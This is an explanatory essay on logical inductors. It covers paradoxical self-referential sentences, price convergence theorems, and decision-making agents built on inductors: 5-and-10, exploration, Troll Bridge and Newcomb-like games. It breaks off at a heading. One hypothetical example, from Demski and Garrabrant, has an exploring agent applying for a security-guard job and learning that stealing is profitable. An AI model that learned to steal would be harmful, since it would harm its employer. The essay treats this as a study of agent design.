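The program has to contain a sentence about itself. This is possible because one can write a program that reproduces its own source code, and Gödel's diagonal lemma does the same job for sentences of arithmetic. Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day n. For each day, the lemma gives a sentence χₙ for which arithmetic proves

χₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < p.

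"The program outputs left on day n" is a sentence of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues call such sentences paradoxical and compare them to the liar sentence ("this sentence is false") and to the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on a day when he doesn't expect it. Unlike the liar sentence, χₙ always has a consistent truth value, because Pₙ(χₙ) is a definite fraction that either is or isn't below p. The only difficulty is that the inductor has to set that fraction.

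To choose well, the inductor needs some ability to estimate its own prices. The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues applies to any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a fast program can write out, and to a pair of bounds such as 0.2 and 0.4. If the price of φₙ on day n is inside the bounds by more than a small margin, the inductor gives a price near 1 to "the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.2 and 0.4". If the price is outside the bounds by more than the margin, it gives that sentence a price near 0. The error in both cases tends to 0 as n grows, and the margin can shrink to 0 at any rate that a fast program can compute.

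This already rules out most prices for a paradoxical sentence. Let p be 0.8, and suppose the price of χₙ kept returning to 0.3. On those days the inductor would assign a probability near 1 to the price being between 0.2 and 0.4, which implies that χₙ is true. It would therefore price χₙ at 0.3 while pricing a sentence that implies χₙ near 1. At a price of 0.95, it would assign a probability near 1 to χₙ being false. The inductor can be uncertain about χₙ only when the price is so close to 0.8 that the introspection theorem no longer applies.

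### What a trader would earn at the wrong price

The paradox resistance theorem makes this exact. For any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, and any sequence of paradoxical sentences with threshold p that a fast program can write out, Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p. The proof shows that a trader could otherwise make unlimited money. With a threshold of 0.8, one share has these results:

| Price | Program's output | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
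|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | left | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.7999 | left | +0.2001 | −0.2001 |
| 0.80 | right | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| 0.90 | right | −0.90 | +0.90 |

Ideally, a trader would buy whenever the price is below 0.8, but its orders must vary continuously with the price. On day n, it therefore buys a full share if the price is 0.8 − 1/n or lower, nothing if the price is 0.8 or higher, and a linearly decreasing fraction of a share in between. On day 100, for example, it buys one share at 0.79 and half a share at 0.795. Because it buys nothing at 0.8 or above, it never buys a share in a false sentence.

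Write Bₙ for the amount it buys, and let W(χₙ) be 1 if χₙ is true in world W and 0 if it is false. In every world consistent with the axioms,

Bₙ × (1 − W(χₙ)) = 0,

because either the price is at least 0.8 and Bₙ is 0, or the price is below 0.8 and χₙ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when a combination of shares is certain to be worth some fixed amount, its price must tend to that amount. It follows that

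Bₙ × (1 − Pₙ(χₙ)) → 0.

If the price were 0.7 or lower on infinitely many days, then on each of those days from day 10 onwards, Bₙ would be 1 and the product would be at least 0.3, so the product couldn't tend to 0. The same reasoning rules out any other fixed gap below 0.8. A similar argument, using a trader that sells above 0.8, rules out fixed gaps above 0.8.

The trader also has to limit its risk. The deductive process can confirm χₙ only by working out the inductor's price for day n, which takes far more than n steps. Until then, χₙ is still false in some possible worlds, where a trader that bought a share at 70 cents has lost 70 cents. If the trader bought a share every day, its losses in such worlds could grow without limit, and it would not count as exploiting the market.

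The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total. On day n, it spends at most n steps checking whether the deductive process has settled its earlier purchases, and it buys again only once they are settled. If the price is too low on infinitely many days, the trader always gets another chance to buy, and its profits grow without limit.

A trader's profits may grow extremely slowly. If a sentence from day n took until day 2ⁿ to settle, a trader who bought on day 5 could buy again on day 32, and then not until after day 4 billion. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that cleverer traders would make money faster, but the theorem gives no date by which the price must be close to p.

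### Prices on both sides of 0.8

The inductor's price has to be below 0.8 on some days and at or above 0.8 on others. If the inductor posted exactly 0.8 every day, the program would always go right, since 0.8 is not below 0.8, and a trader who sold one share a day would keep 80 cents each time. If the price were always slightly below 0.8, the program would always go left, and a trader who bought one share a day would make about 20 cents each time.

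Over ten days with prices extremely close to 0.8, someone who buys one share a day spends about 8 dollars. If the program goes left on eight of those days, the buyer gets 8 dollars back and gains nothing. If it went left on nine, the buyer would make a dollar. A buyer who kept making money this way would have more to bet, and their orders would push the price to 0.8 or above more often.

The individual forecasts are still poor. Each is off by about 0.2 when the program goes left and by about 0.8 when it goes right, so the average error is 0.32 if the program goes left 80 per cent of the time.

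Garrabrant and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend claims that at 10am tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you become very sure that the claim is true, you should become less sure of it, and if you become fairly sure that it is false, you should become much more sure that it is true. As 10am approaches, these corrections push your belief so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side the scanner will find it on. This only works if the scanner measures your confidence more precisely than you can. If you could read your belief as exactly as the scanner does, you would know at 10am whether the claim was true, and your belief would be wrong.

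The inductor's difficulty with each sentence is temporary. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can compute Pₙ(χₙ) exactly and check whether it was below 0.8. The inductor's probability for χₙ then moves towards 0 or 1 and stays there, while the program reads the probability of a new sentence.

### How often the program goes left

The price converges to 0.8, but the share of days on which the program goes left need not. What is guaranteed about that share comes from a theorem called recurring unbiasedness. Write tᵢ for the outcome on day i, counted as 1 if the program went left and 0 if it went right. Choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each day, using a fast program whose choices can depend on prices as long as they do so continuously. The weights must add up to infinity, so that the test never runs out of days. The bias after n days is

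Σᵢ wᵢ × (Pᵢ(χᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this bias has 0 as a limit point, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0. With every weight equal to 1, the share of left days keeps returning to 0.8. The same holds when efficiently computable weights of this kind pick out only some of the days, such as odd-numbered days or days when the price has just risen.

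Between returns to 50 per cent, the share of true sentences can move far from it. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a very distant digit of pi is even. A predictor that can't compute those digits should give every sentence a probability of one half. If true and false blocks happened to alternate, about 91 per cent of all sentences so far would be true at the end of each true block, and about 9 per cent at the end of each false one. The share would pass through 50 per cent once per block, which is enough to make 50 per cent a limit point.

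The theorem allows the program to behave similarly, going left for thousands of days in a row and then right for even longer. A trader who could spot such a run early would profit. But the deductive process may take so long to confirm the program's outputs that the run ends before any trader can be sure it began. Traders can't infer yesterday's output from yesterday's price either, because they see prices only to a finite precision and the price was extremely close to the threshold.

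This is weaker than smooth calibration, which a forecaster can achieve by a known date if it sees each outcome before making its next forecast. Logical inductors also do better when they get feedback in time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the bias does converge to 0 on a sequence of days so far apart that a fast program can work out what happened on each before the next arrives. The share of those days on which the program being predicted goes left therefore converges to 0.8.

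The trader behind this result bets a fixed fraction of its wealth each time. For example, suppose it starts with a dollar and always buys a tenth of a share for each dollar it has, at 80 cents a share. Its wealth rises by 2 per cent when the program goes left and falls by 8 per cent when it goes right. If the program went left on 85 of the first 100 days the trader bet, the trader would have about 1.54 dollars, and if that rate continued, its wealth would grow exponentially. It can never lose more than its original dollar.

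The theorems concern sequences, so they guarantee nothing about a single day, when the inductor may not yet have learned how a given sentence depends on its price. This also limits how far one can rely on the program as a coin. An ordinary coin's share of heads settles down in any subsequence chosen in advance, and nobody can compute the next toss, whereas the program's outputs may come in long runs, and anyone with enough time to compute the exact price can work out each output.

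### Why the program can do what no trader can

Each day the program does the opposite of what is forecast, but no trader can make steady money by betting on that. The program's output depends only on whether the price is below 0.8, so a difference in the billionth decimal place can reverse it, whereas a trader's order can change only gradually as the price changes.

For example, suppose a trader orders (0.8 − price)/0.001 shares, up to a maximum of one share bought or sold. It buys a full share at 0.799 and sells one at 0.801. The algorithm described earlier sets prices so that the pool of traders gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which is about a millionth of a dollar on day 20. If this trader were alone in the market, the price on day 20 would have to be within about 5 billionths of 0.8, so the trader would buy or sell at most about 5 millionths of a share. The program would still turn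 left or right depending on whether the price was below 0.8.

Making the trader more sensitive doesn't help, because the algorithm has the trader's rule before it sets the price and can move the price even closer to 0.8. Only a trader whose orders jumped at 0.8 could profit at every price, and the definition excludes such traders. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that something like this restriction is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself. They also mention an alternative in which each trader sees random draws instead of prices, with each sentence it queries coming up "true" with probability equal to its price.

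The restriction protects the inductor from losing money to traders, but it doesn't help someone outside the market who acts on a single forecast, such as the traveller who carried an umbrella only on dry days.

### What the inductor has to know about the program

In the election example, a forecaster had to know the voters' reaction function and solve an equation. A logical inductor doesn't need to be given an equation, but the theorem has two comparable requirements.

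First, the axioms must prove, for each day, that the program goes left exactly when the price is below p. Published source code is enough, because arithmetic can express what the code does. The inductor doesn't need to have found the proof by day n. The condition fails if the code is secret and nobody ever reports the program's outputs. In some worlds consistent with the axioms, the price is then 0.3 and the program goes right. A trader who buys at 0.3 can never be sure of being paid, so the price could stay at 0.3 forever while the program went left every day.

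A log of the program's outputs can replace its source code, provided the log is accurate and continues to be updated. If each output eventually enters the deductive process as an observation, traders' shares settle, and buying below 0.8 is profitable again.

The second condition is that a fast program can write out the sentences. This is much easier than running the program they describe, because the nth sentence need only contain the code and the number n, while running the code means computing the inductor's price. But a reasoner could break this condition by padding its code. If the code for day n were 2ⁿ characters long, no fast trader could write an order for that day's sentence in time. The algorithm gives a price of 0 to any sentence that no trader in the pool mentions, so the program would go left every day against a forecast of 0, and no trader could correct the forecast.

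A reasoner could also keep the code short but hide the threshold, for example by setting it to 0.8 on some days and 0.2 on others, depending on whether a remote digit of pi is even. Fast programs can write the sentences but can't tell which threshold applies. At any price between 0.2 and 0.8, the program goes left on the days with the higher threshold, which is about half of them. If the digits look random to every fast program, the only price at which neither buyers nor sellers profit is 0.5. The inductor can find this price without knowing the threshold, but its price no longer follows the threshold from day to day.

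If the threshold is fixed and public, a reasoner can steer the inductor's price by choosing the threshold. For example, setting it to 0.93 leads the inductor to give "left" a probability of 0.93. Each day's forecast still misses, but over many days the forecasts match the frequencies in the limited sense above. As with the bloc of voters, the reasoner has to give something up, because the program must actually go left on about 93 per cent of days (whenever that share settles down).

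Only one price is consistent with the program's rule. The post *logical inductors in multistable situations* considers sentences that behave like "this statement is true", for which several prices may be consistent, and in the extreme case every price is. As with the driver whose forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent would both come true, the logical induction criterion doesn't determine which one the inductor adopts.

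### Trusting a later price

If a program is going to act against the inductor's price next month, should the inductor trust that price today? In ordinary probability theory, a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already believe it today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors, whose beliefs change with further computation as well as with new evidence. Today's price for a sentence tends towards the price the inductor expects to give it on a chosen later day.

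Their self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later price for φ being above q, is at least q. For example, even if an inductor now gives φ a low probability, its probability for φ conditional on a later price above 95 per cent is at least 95 per cent.

Taken literally, this fails for a paradoxical sentence. Let φ be true exactly when its price on the later day is below 0.5. Today's price is about 0.5, so the inductor assigns a probability of about 0.5 to the later price being 0.5 or more. But φ is false by definition whenever the later price is 0.5 or more, so its probability given such a price is 0, when it should be at least 0.5.

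The theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp condition with a continuous indicator. Write I for a weight that is 0 if the later price is q or lower, 1 if it is q + δ or higher, and in between rises in a straight line. Here δ is a small margin, which can shrink over time. Let E stand for the inductor's expected value today, and count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

E[φ × I] ≥ q × E[I],

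up to an error that tends to 0.

If q = 0.5 and a sharp condition replaced I, the left side would be 0 and the right side 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the inequality would be false. With the continuous indicator, the later price exceeds 0.5 by much less than δ, so I is almost 0, both sides are close to 0, and the inequality holds. If q = 0.49 and δ = 0.001, a later price near 0.5 makes I equal to 1. The left side is then about 0.5 and the right side is 0.49, so the inequality holds again.

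The inductor therefore trusts its later price when it considers only the approximate value of that price. Assuming the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ a probability of about 0.5, but assuming the later price will be exactly 0.5, it assigns φ a probability close to 0, which is correct because the program goes right at that price.

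## An agent that chooses its actions by asking a logical inductor

The program in the previous section looked up a forecast of its own action in order to contradict it. An agent can also use a logical inductor's forecasts to choose its actions. For each option, it looks up a forecast of what happens if it takes that option, called a conditional forecast, and then takes the option with the best forecast. This agent isn't trying to make the forecasts wrong, but if the inductor mistakenly forecasts a bad outcome for a good option, the agent never takes that option and so never discovers the mistake.

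### Five dollars or ten

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that cares only about money and can take either 5 or 10 dollars each day. It takes 5 if the inductor's expected payoff is higher conditional on taking 5 than on taking 10, and otherwise it takes 10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent takes 5 every day, although one would hope that it eventually takes 10 every day.

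In this inductor, a single trader starts with most of the money. It bets that taking 5 leads to 5 dollars and that taking 10 leads to nothing. No other trader has enough money to move these forecasts much, so the agent takes 5. The trader's bets about taking 5 are accurate, and its bets about taking 10 are void because the agent didn't take 10, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

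A void bet is possible because traders can build conditional bets out of ordinary shares. Suppose a share of "the agent takes 10" costs 0.02 dollars and a share of "the agent takes 10 and receives 10 dollars" costs 0.0002 dollars. The second price is 1 per cent of the first, so the inductor gives the agent a 1 per cent chance of receiving the money if it takes 10. A trader who knows the chance is higher can buy one share of the second sentence and sell a hundredth of a share of the first, at no overall cost (0.0002 − 0.01 × 0.02 = 0). If the agent takes 10 and gets the money, this trader wins 99 cents from the rich trader, who took the other side of the bet. If the agent takes 5, both shares are worthless and neither trader gains or loses anything. The agent always takes 5, so the better-informed trader never earns anything.

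Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process confirms each day's choice before the next day. If confirmation takes longer, the rich trader can do the same thing on days that are further apart.

The argument has a gap in this simplest case, because it is easy to prove that taking 10 dollars yields 10 dollars. The post *passing troll bridge* points out that the standard algorithm scales down a trader's order only if the order could lose more than the trader's budget in some world that is still possible. Once the deductive process has proved this payoff, a bet on 10 dollars can't lose in any such world, so a trader with almost no money can place an enormous order that outweighs the rich trader's. Sam Eisenstat, in a comment on Garrabrant's post, likewise says that provability can solve this example, and that the example is meant to illustrate decisions whose payoffs the agent can't prove in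 time.

Suppose, for instance, that the 10 dollars are in a box that opens only if a very long computation gives a certain result, and that it always gives that result. The inductor then has to learn what happens when the agent chooses the box by looking at past days when it did, but the agent has never chosen the box.

### The same mistake without a market

Agents that rely on proofs instead of prices can make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what each choice would yield. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so is better, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

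If there is a proof of P, the agent finds it and takes the 5 dollars. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and arithmetic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. So a proof of P exists, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the 5 dollars.

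The small chance that an agent's hardware will fail doesn't necessarily make its forecasts about actions it rarely takes more useful. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would do so only if the damage had made it insane. If that is its only reason for going left, its forecast for going right is unrelated to what the right-hand path is like.

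### Exploration

Garrabrant's remedy is to make the agent occasionally take an action that doesn't look best. The agent chooses a small number ε, such as 0.01, and follows these rules in order:

1. If the price of "the agent takes 5" is below ε, take 5.
2. If the price of "the agent takes 10" is below ε, take 10.
3. Otherwise, take whichever has the higher conditional forecast.

The first two rules work like the biased coin from the previous section. While the conditional forecasts favour taking 5, the price of "the agent takes 10" stays close to 0.01, and the agent takes 10 on about one day in a hundred.

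On those days the rich trader's bets are no longer void. Suppose it has 1,000 dollars and needs ten of the conditional bets above each day to keep the forecast down. It loses nearly 10 dollars whenever the agent takes 10, so it runs out of money after about a hundred such days, or roughly 10,000 days in all. The forecast for taking 10 then rises, and the agent takes 10 except when it explores. More exactly, the share of days on which the agent takes 5 keeps returning to ε or below, though the share may be higher in between.

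Garrabrant later described a version that doesn't compare forecasts at all. In this game, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. Unless it is exploring, the agent asks what it probably did given that it won, and then copies that distribution. If it goes left with probability q, the share of its wins that come from going left is

q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q/(1 + q).

Starting from q = 0.5, this rule gives 0.67, then 0.8, then 0.89. The inductor's forecast has to match what the agent does, so q must equal 2q/(1 + q), which is true only when q is 0 or 1. At q = 0, the agent always goes right, so all its wins come from going right, and it keeps going right. Exploration rules this out by forcing some left turns, and the agent ends up going left with probability 1 − ε.

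### Exploring less and less often

With ε fixed at 0.01, the agent gives up an average of 5 cents a day forever. It would do better to explore less as time goes on, but it must still explore enough to bankrupt a trader who spreads false forecasts. The post *density zero exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, shows how to do this. "Density zero" means the share of days on which the agent explores tends to 0.

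If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n, the probabilities add up to only 1, so a rich trader can expect about one test ever. If the agent explores with probability 1/n instead, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But a trader might distort the forecasts only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the probabilities for those days, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, again add up to only 1.

In fact, the agent may not explore on those days at all, because its exploration depends on prices, and traders can influence prices. Garrabrant showed this with three traders. Take the left-or-right game again, and suppose the agent explores left on day n only if the price of "the agent goes left" is below 1/n. On the days that are powers of 2, the traders do the following:

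| What the trader does | Why it can go on forever |
|---|---|
| Holds the forecast of winning after going left at 0, using almost all the money in the market | The agent never goes left on these days, so its bets are void |
| Holds the price of "the agent goes left" just above 1/n, so the agent doesn't explore | Its shares are worthless, but they cost only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, or 1 dollar in total for each share it has to hold per day |
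| Holds the forecast of winning after going right very slightly above 0, so right looks better than left | It buys at prices so close to 0 that its total losses are also limited |

The agent goes right on each of these days, although left always wins. If ε stayed at 0.01, the trader supporting the price of "the agent goes left" would lose at least a cent per share each time and would eventually run out of money. If ε shrinks to 0 at any rate that a fast program can compute, the traders can choose days far enough apart that their losses stay limited.

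Ordinary learning agents have a related problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something it can observe only once every 2^t steps.

To prevent this, the agent has to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a fast program can pick out. *Density zero exploration* gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. If today is the kth day in X, then X contributes p(X)/k, and today's probability of exploring is the sum of these contributions.

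For example, suppose the set of all days has weight 1/2 and the powers of 2 have weight 1/4. Day 1,024 is the tenth power of 2, so these two sets contribute 1/2 × 1/1,024 + 1/4 × 1/10, or about 0.0255, to the probability of exploring that day. On day 1,023 they contribute only about 0.0005. Over all the powers of 2, the probabilities of exploring now add up to at least 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. The probability of exploring still tends to 0, because each set's contribution shrinks to 0 and the weights add up to 1.

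The agent also has to find out in reasonable time whether it explored. If it explores too rarely, a trader should be able to profit by selling overpriced shares in "the agent explores". But *a difficulty with density zero exploration* explains that a trader who sells every day may build up unlimited possible losses while waiting for results. A trader who waits for each result before selling again may trade so rarely, and at such steadily shrinking prices, that its total profit stays limited. An update to the post resolves this by assuming a computable limit on the delay. One can then pick days far enough apart that each result arrives before the next chosen day, and the agent explores infinitely often on those days.

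### Actions that cannot be undone

Exploration works only if the agent survives its experiments. If one action destroys everything and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of trying it each day, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 days. Density-zero exploration only delays the disaster, because it still requires trying every action infinitely often.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind about agents whose performance approaches the best achievable from their current position in every computable environment. They assume only that the agent's real environment never offers near-maximum reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

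They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human who already knows which actions are dangerous. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. This guarantee is weaker, since the agent may never find a good option that the mentor doesn't know about.

### When exploring differs from deciding

Exploration also fails if an action has different effects when the agent takes it as an experiment than when it does so regularly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, or might not think it worth punishing. An agent that learned from this that stealing is profitable, and began to steal regularly, would not get the job.

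Garrabrant describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has about as much computing power as the agent and tries to imitate it. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the agent always makes the same move, it does best by cooperating, which earns it 2 points a round.

The opponent can't predict when the agent will explore, so it cooperates with the same probability, q, whether or not the agent defects in that round. Cooperating therefore earns the agent 2q on average, and defecting earns it 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. If both players start out cooperating with q = 0.99, the agent's occasional defections earn 2.98 instead of 1.98. Once the inductor learns this, the agent switches to defecting. The opponent then learns to imitate the defection, and q falls to about 0.01.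 Defecting still earns 1 point more than cooperating, so the agent keeps defecting, though it now earns about 1 point a round instead of 2.

The inductor's forecasts are accurate throughout. In each round, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, given what the opponent is about to do. But the forecasts don't account for how the agent's general habit affects the opponent.

Another of Garrabrant's examples adds a bonus to the 5-and-10 problem. Besides the money it takes, the agent receives 100 dollars times the inductor's price for "the agent takes 5". If it took 5 on 99 per cent of days, it would get about 104 dollars on each of those days. But the price is already fixed when the agent acts, so taking 10 always pays 5 dollars more. The agent learns to take 10 and gets about 11 dollars a day. This is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards agents it expects to turn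 down extra money.

Agents that learn the average payoff of each action have the same difficulty, even without a logical inductor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that such an agent can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose actions are still the best choice when others expect the agent to follow it. Always taking 5 isn't ratifiable, because an agent that everyone expects to take 5 would gain by taking 10. Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), an agent avoids the problem in a simple Newcomb game by comparing the worst-case results of whole policies.

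Making exploration predictable doesn't solve the problem either. *Predictable Exploration* points out that if the inductor can predict when the agent will explore, its forecasts for other actions may again be poor when the agent isn't exploring. In a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who can see that the agent is about to cooperate may defect. The post proposes that the agent experiment with policies instead of single actions.

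### Information the agent would rather not use

Garrabrant calls the problem with untaken actions the first obstacle to using a logical inductor for decisions. The second obstacle concerns an agent that has information that a powerful predictor lacks. Each day the agent sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and then takes 5 or 10 dollars. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives 100 dollars multiplied by the predictor's probability that it would have taken 5 dollars had the bit been 0.

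The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1. This earns 5 dollars on half the days and 110 on the other half, or 57.50 on average. But an agent that has seen a 0 gets no bonus that day whatever the prediction is, so it takes 10. An agent that has seen a 1 can't change what it would have done after a 0, so it takes 10 as well. The predictor correctly predicts that the agent would take 10 after a 0, so the agent gets no bonus and earns about 10 dollars a day.

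Before seeing the bit, the agent would have wanted to commit to the better policy. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player with a weak hand may have to act in a costly way so that opponents can't tell when the player has a strong one.

In ordinary probability theory, an agent can choose a policy using the beliefs it had before it saw the bit, an approach called updateless decision theory. Nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor, because its earlier prices come from an earlier stage of computation, and the agent can't return to them as it could to a fixed set of initial beliefs.

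### Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Eisenstat, the environment punishes exploration. An agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, such as exploration, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

Suppose a simple learning agent starts out staying put and crosses the bridge only when it explores. The bridge explodes every time, so the agent concludes that crossing loses it 10 points. That is true when it crosses to explore but false when it crosses deliberately. If it had initially expected crossing to go well enough, it would have crossed deliberately and collected 10 points a day. Demski doesn't blame the learner, since you shouldn't keep reaching into a fire that has burned you every time.

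An agent that reasons about proofs can fail even if it starts out crossing. For such an agent, the troll also blows up the bridge if arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning that one can prove a contradiction from its axioms. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses today, the bridge explodes". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of B, and the agent has found it.
2. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it crosses only if it is exploring or arithmetic is inconsistent.
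3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so B is true.
4. A proof of B would therefore make B true, and by Löb's theorem B is provable.

The agent then stops crossing except when it explores. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that the bridge would explode.

According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each day, until it finds this proof and stops. Demski leaves out the details for this case. *passing troll bridge* concludes more cautiously that the standard algorithm "appears to allow" this failure. The reason is the same feature that helped the agent take 10 dollars earlier. Once a proof of B appears, even a trader with little money can bet enormous sums on it, so the agent comes to believe B, as step 2 requires.

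The post therefore changes the algorithm to limit how many shares a trader can buy or sell according to the money it has left. It also adds a rich trader that supports the forecast that crossing is safe. A proof of B might then fail to convince the agent, so step 2 wouldn't follow and the agent could keep crossing. The argument depends on an unproved claim about gamblers with unequal bankrolls, and on news about past crossings arriving in an unbiased order. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader whose bets grow fast enough can exploit it. The post says the market still has all the properties proved in the original paper.

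Some readers thought the agent was right not to cross. One commenter argued that an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own reasoning consistent, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. Demski accepts much of this for agents that require proof, but not for agents that weigh probabilities. An agent that weighs probabilities could treat crossing as a reasonable gamble, and its only reason for calling crossing dumb is that it has already decided not to cross. This seems right to me, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the agent needs exploration, or a similar rule, to avoid the mistake in the 5-and-10 problem, and that rule gives the troll a reason to blow up the bridge.

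### Forecasts made separately for each action

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes telling the traders which action to consider. Each day, the algorithm gives every trader a possible action, such as "take 10", and the trader returns its bets on what would happen if the agent took it. The algorithm repeats this for each action, computing a separate set of prices each time. The agent compares the expected payoffs under these sets of prices and picks an action. The algorithm then updates the traders' wealth using only the bets they made for the action the agent took.

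This gives the agent a forecast even for an action it is certain not to take, where the usual formula for conditional probability would divide 0 by 0. But it doesn't ensure the forecast is accurate. A rich trader could predict 5 dollars when given "take 5" and 0 dollars when given "take 10". The agent would take 5, and the algorithm would score the trader only on its correct prediction. Benson-Tilsen presents the scheme as a natural baseline and says it probably still has this problem.

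*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use forecasts for untaken actions. Instead, each hypothesis consists of a recommended action and a promised reward. The agent also estimates its own reward, and its estimates must not be too high on average. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, the agent must follow the recommendation infinitely often. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards from following it fall far enough short of those promised.

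In the 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the 10 dollars and predicts a payoff of 10 dollars. An agent that always took 5 could expect only 5 dollars without overestimating its payoff, so it would have to test this hypothesis. The hypothesis's prediction is correct every time it is tested, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its average payoff rises to 10 dollars. The theory doesn't require random exploration, which Oesterheld and colleagues consider an unsatisfactory requirement for a rational agent. But the agent still has to test every hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher payoff than the agent expects, including one that recommends an irreversible action.

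### Whether this is manipulation

"Manipulation" is a misleading word for the original 5-and-10 problem, because nobody benefits when the agent takes 5. The rich trader is a program simulated inside the inductor and doesn't profit from the agent's choice, though a trader in a real market might. Eisenstat explains that people imagine a hostile trader because a logical inductor's behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so they look at the worst case. The example therefore shows how the mistake could arise, not that a typical inductor would make it. Because the argument has a gap when payoffs are easy to prove, it doesn't even establish that the logical induction criterion permits the mistake in the original problem.

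The inductor is also not wrong in the sense used so far, because there is no outcome to compare with its forecast for taking 10. The case is closer to that of the driver for whom forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent would both come true, except that the traders' starting wealth, rather than a driver, determines which forecast the inductor settles on. I would call the result a self-confirming mistake.

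This becomes manipulation if someone causes it deliberately. Whoever sets the traders' starting wealth could use it to choose the agent's habits. Demski and Garrabrant also note that a predictor who tells an agent what it will do can control it by choosing among the predictions it would fulfil. An outsider with no access to the inductor could imitate the troll. Suppose an agent buys from one supplier and occasionally tries a competitor. If the first supplier can tell which orders are experiments, it can sabotage just those deliveries, and the agent will correctly learn that its experiments go badly.

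## A predictor and a reasoner with unequal computing power

Most of the reasoners so far could look up the forecast before acting. A predictor might keep its forecast secret, so that the reasoner has to work it out. Whether the reasoner can do so depends on how much computing power each side has.

### A person who wants to defeat a prediction

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that secrecy doesn't protect the predictor. The argument concerns a "contrapredictive" person, who cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option she ends up with. For example, her options might be worth between 0 and 10 dollars to her, while surprising the predictor is worth 20. There are three premises:

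1. She chooses rationally and is free to take any of two or more options.
2. She is contrapredictive.
3. She knows all the information the predictor uses, and has time to calculate everything that follows from it before she must choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the reasoner will take option A. She can work this out too, so she takes B instead. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

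Reversing the prediction doesn't help the predictor, because she duplicates its final prediction. Tossing a coin would be a weaker strategy for her, since with two options the predictor would still be right half the time. An onlooker who knows the prediction might predict that she will take B, unless she wants to defeat the onlooker too. With n options, she can defeat up to n − 1 predictors at once.

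Scriven thought she could defeat statistical predictions in the same way. If the predictor concludes that she will choose from one half of her options r per cent of the time, she can choose from that half 100 − r per cent of the time. But this rule has a fixed point, because a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. To avoid a fixed point, she would need a discontinuous rule, such as always choosing from that half when r is below 50 and never otherwise. The program that went left whenever its price was below 0.5 followed the same rule, and a logical inductor's price for that program still tends to 0.5.

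### The hidden premise

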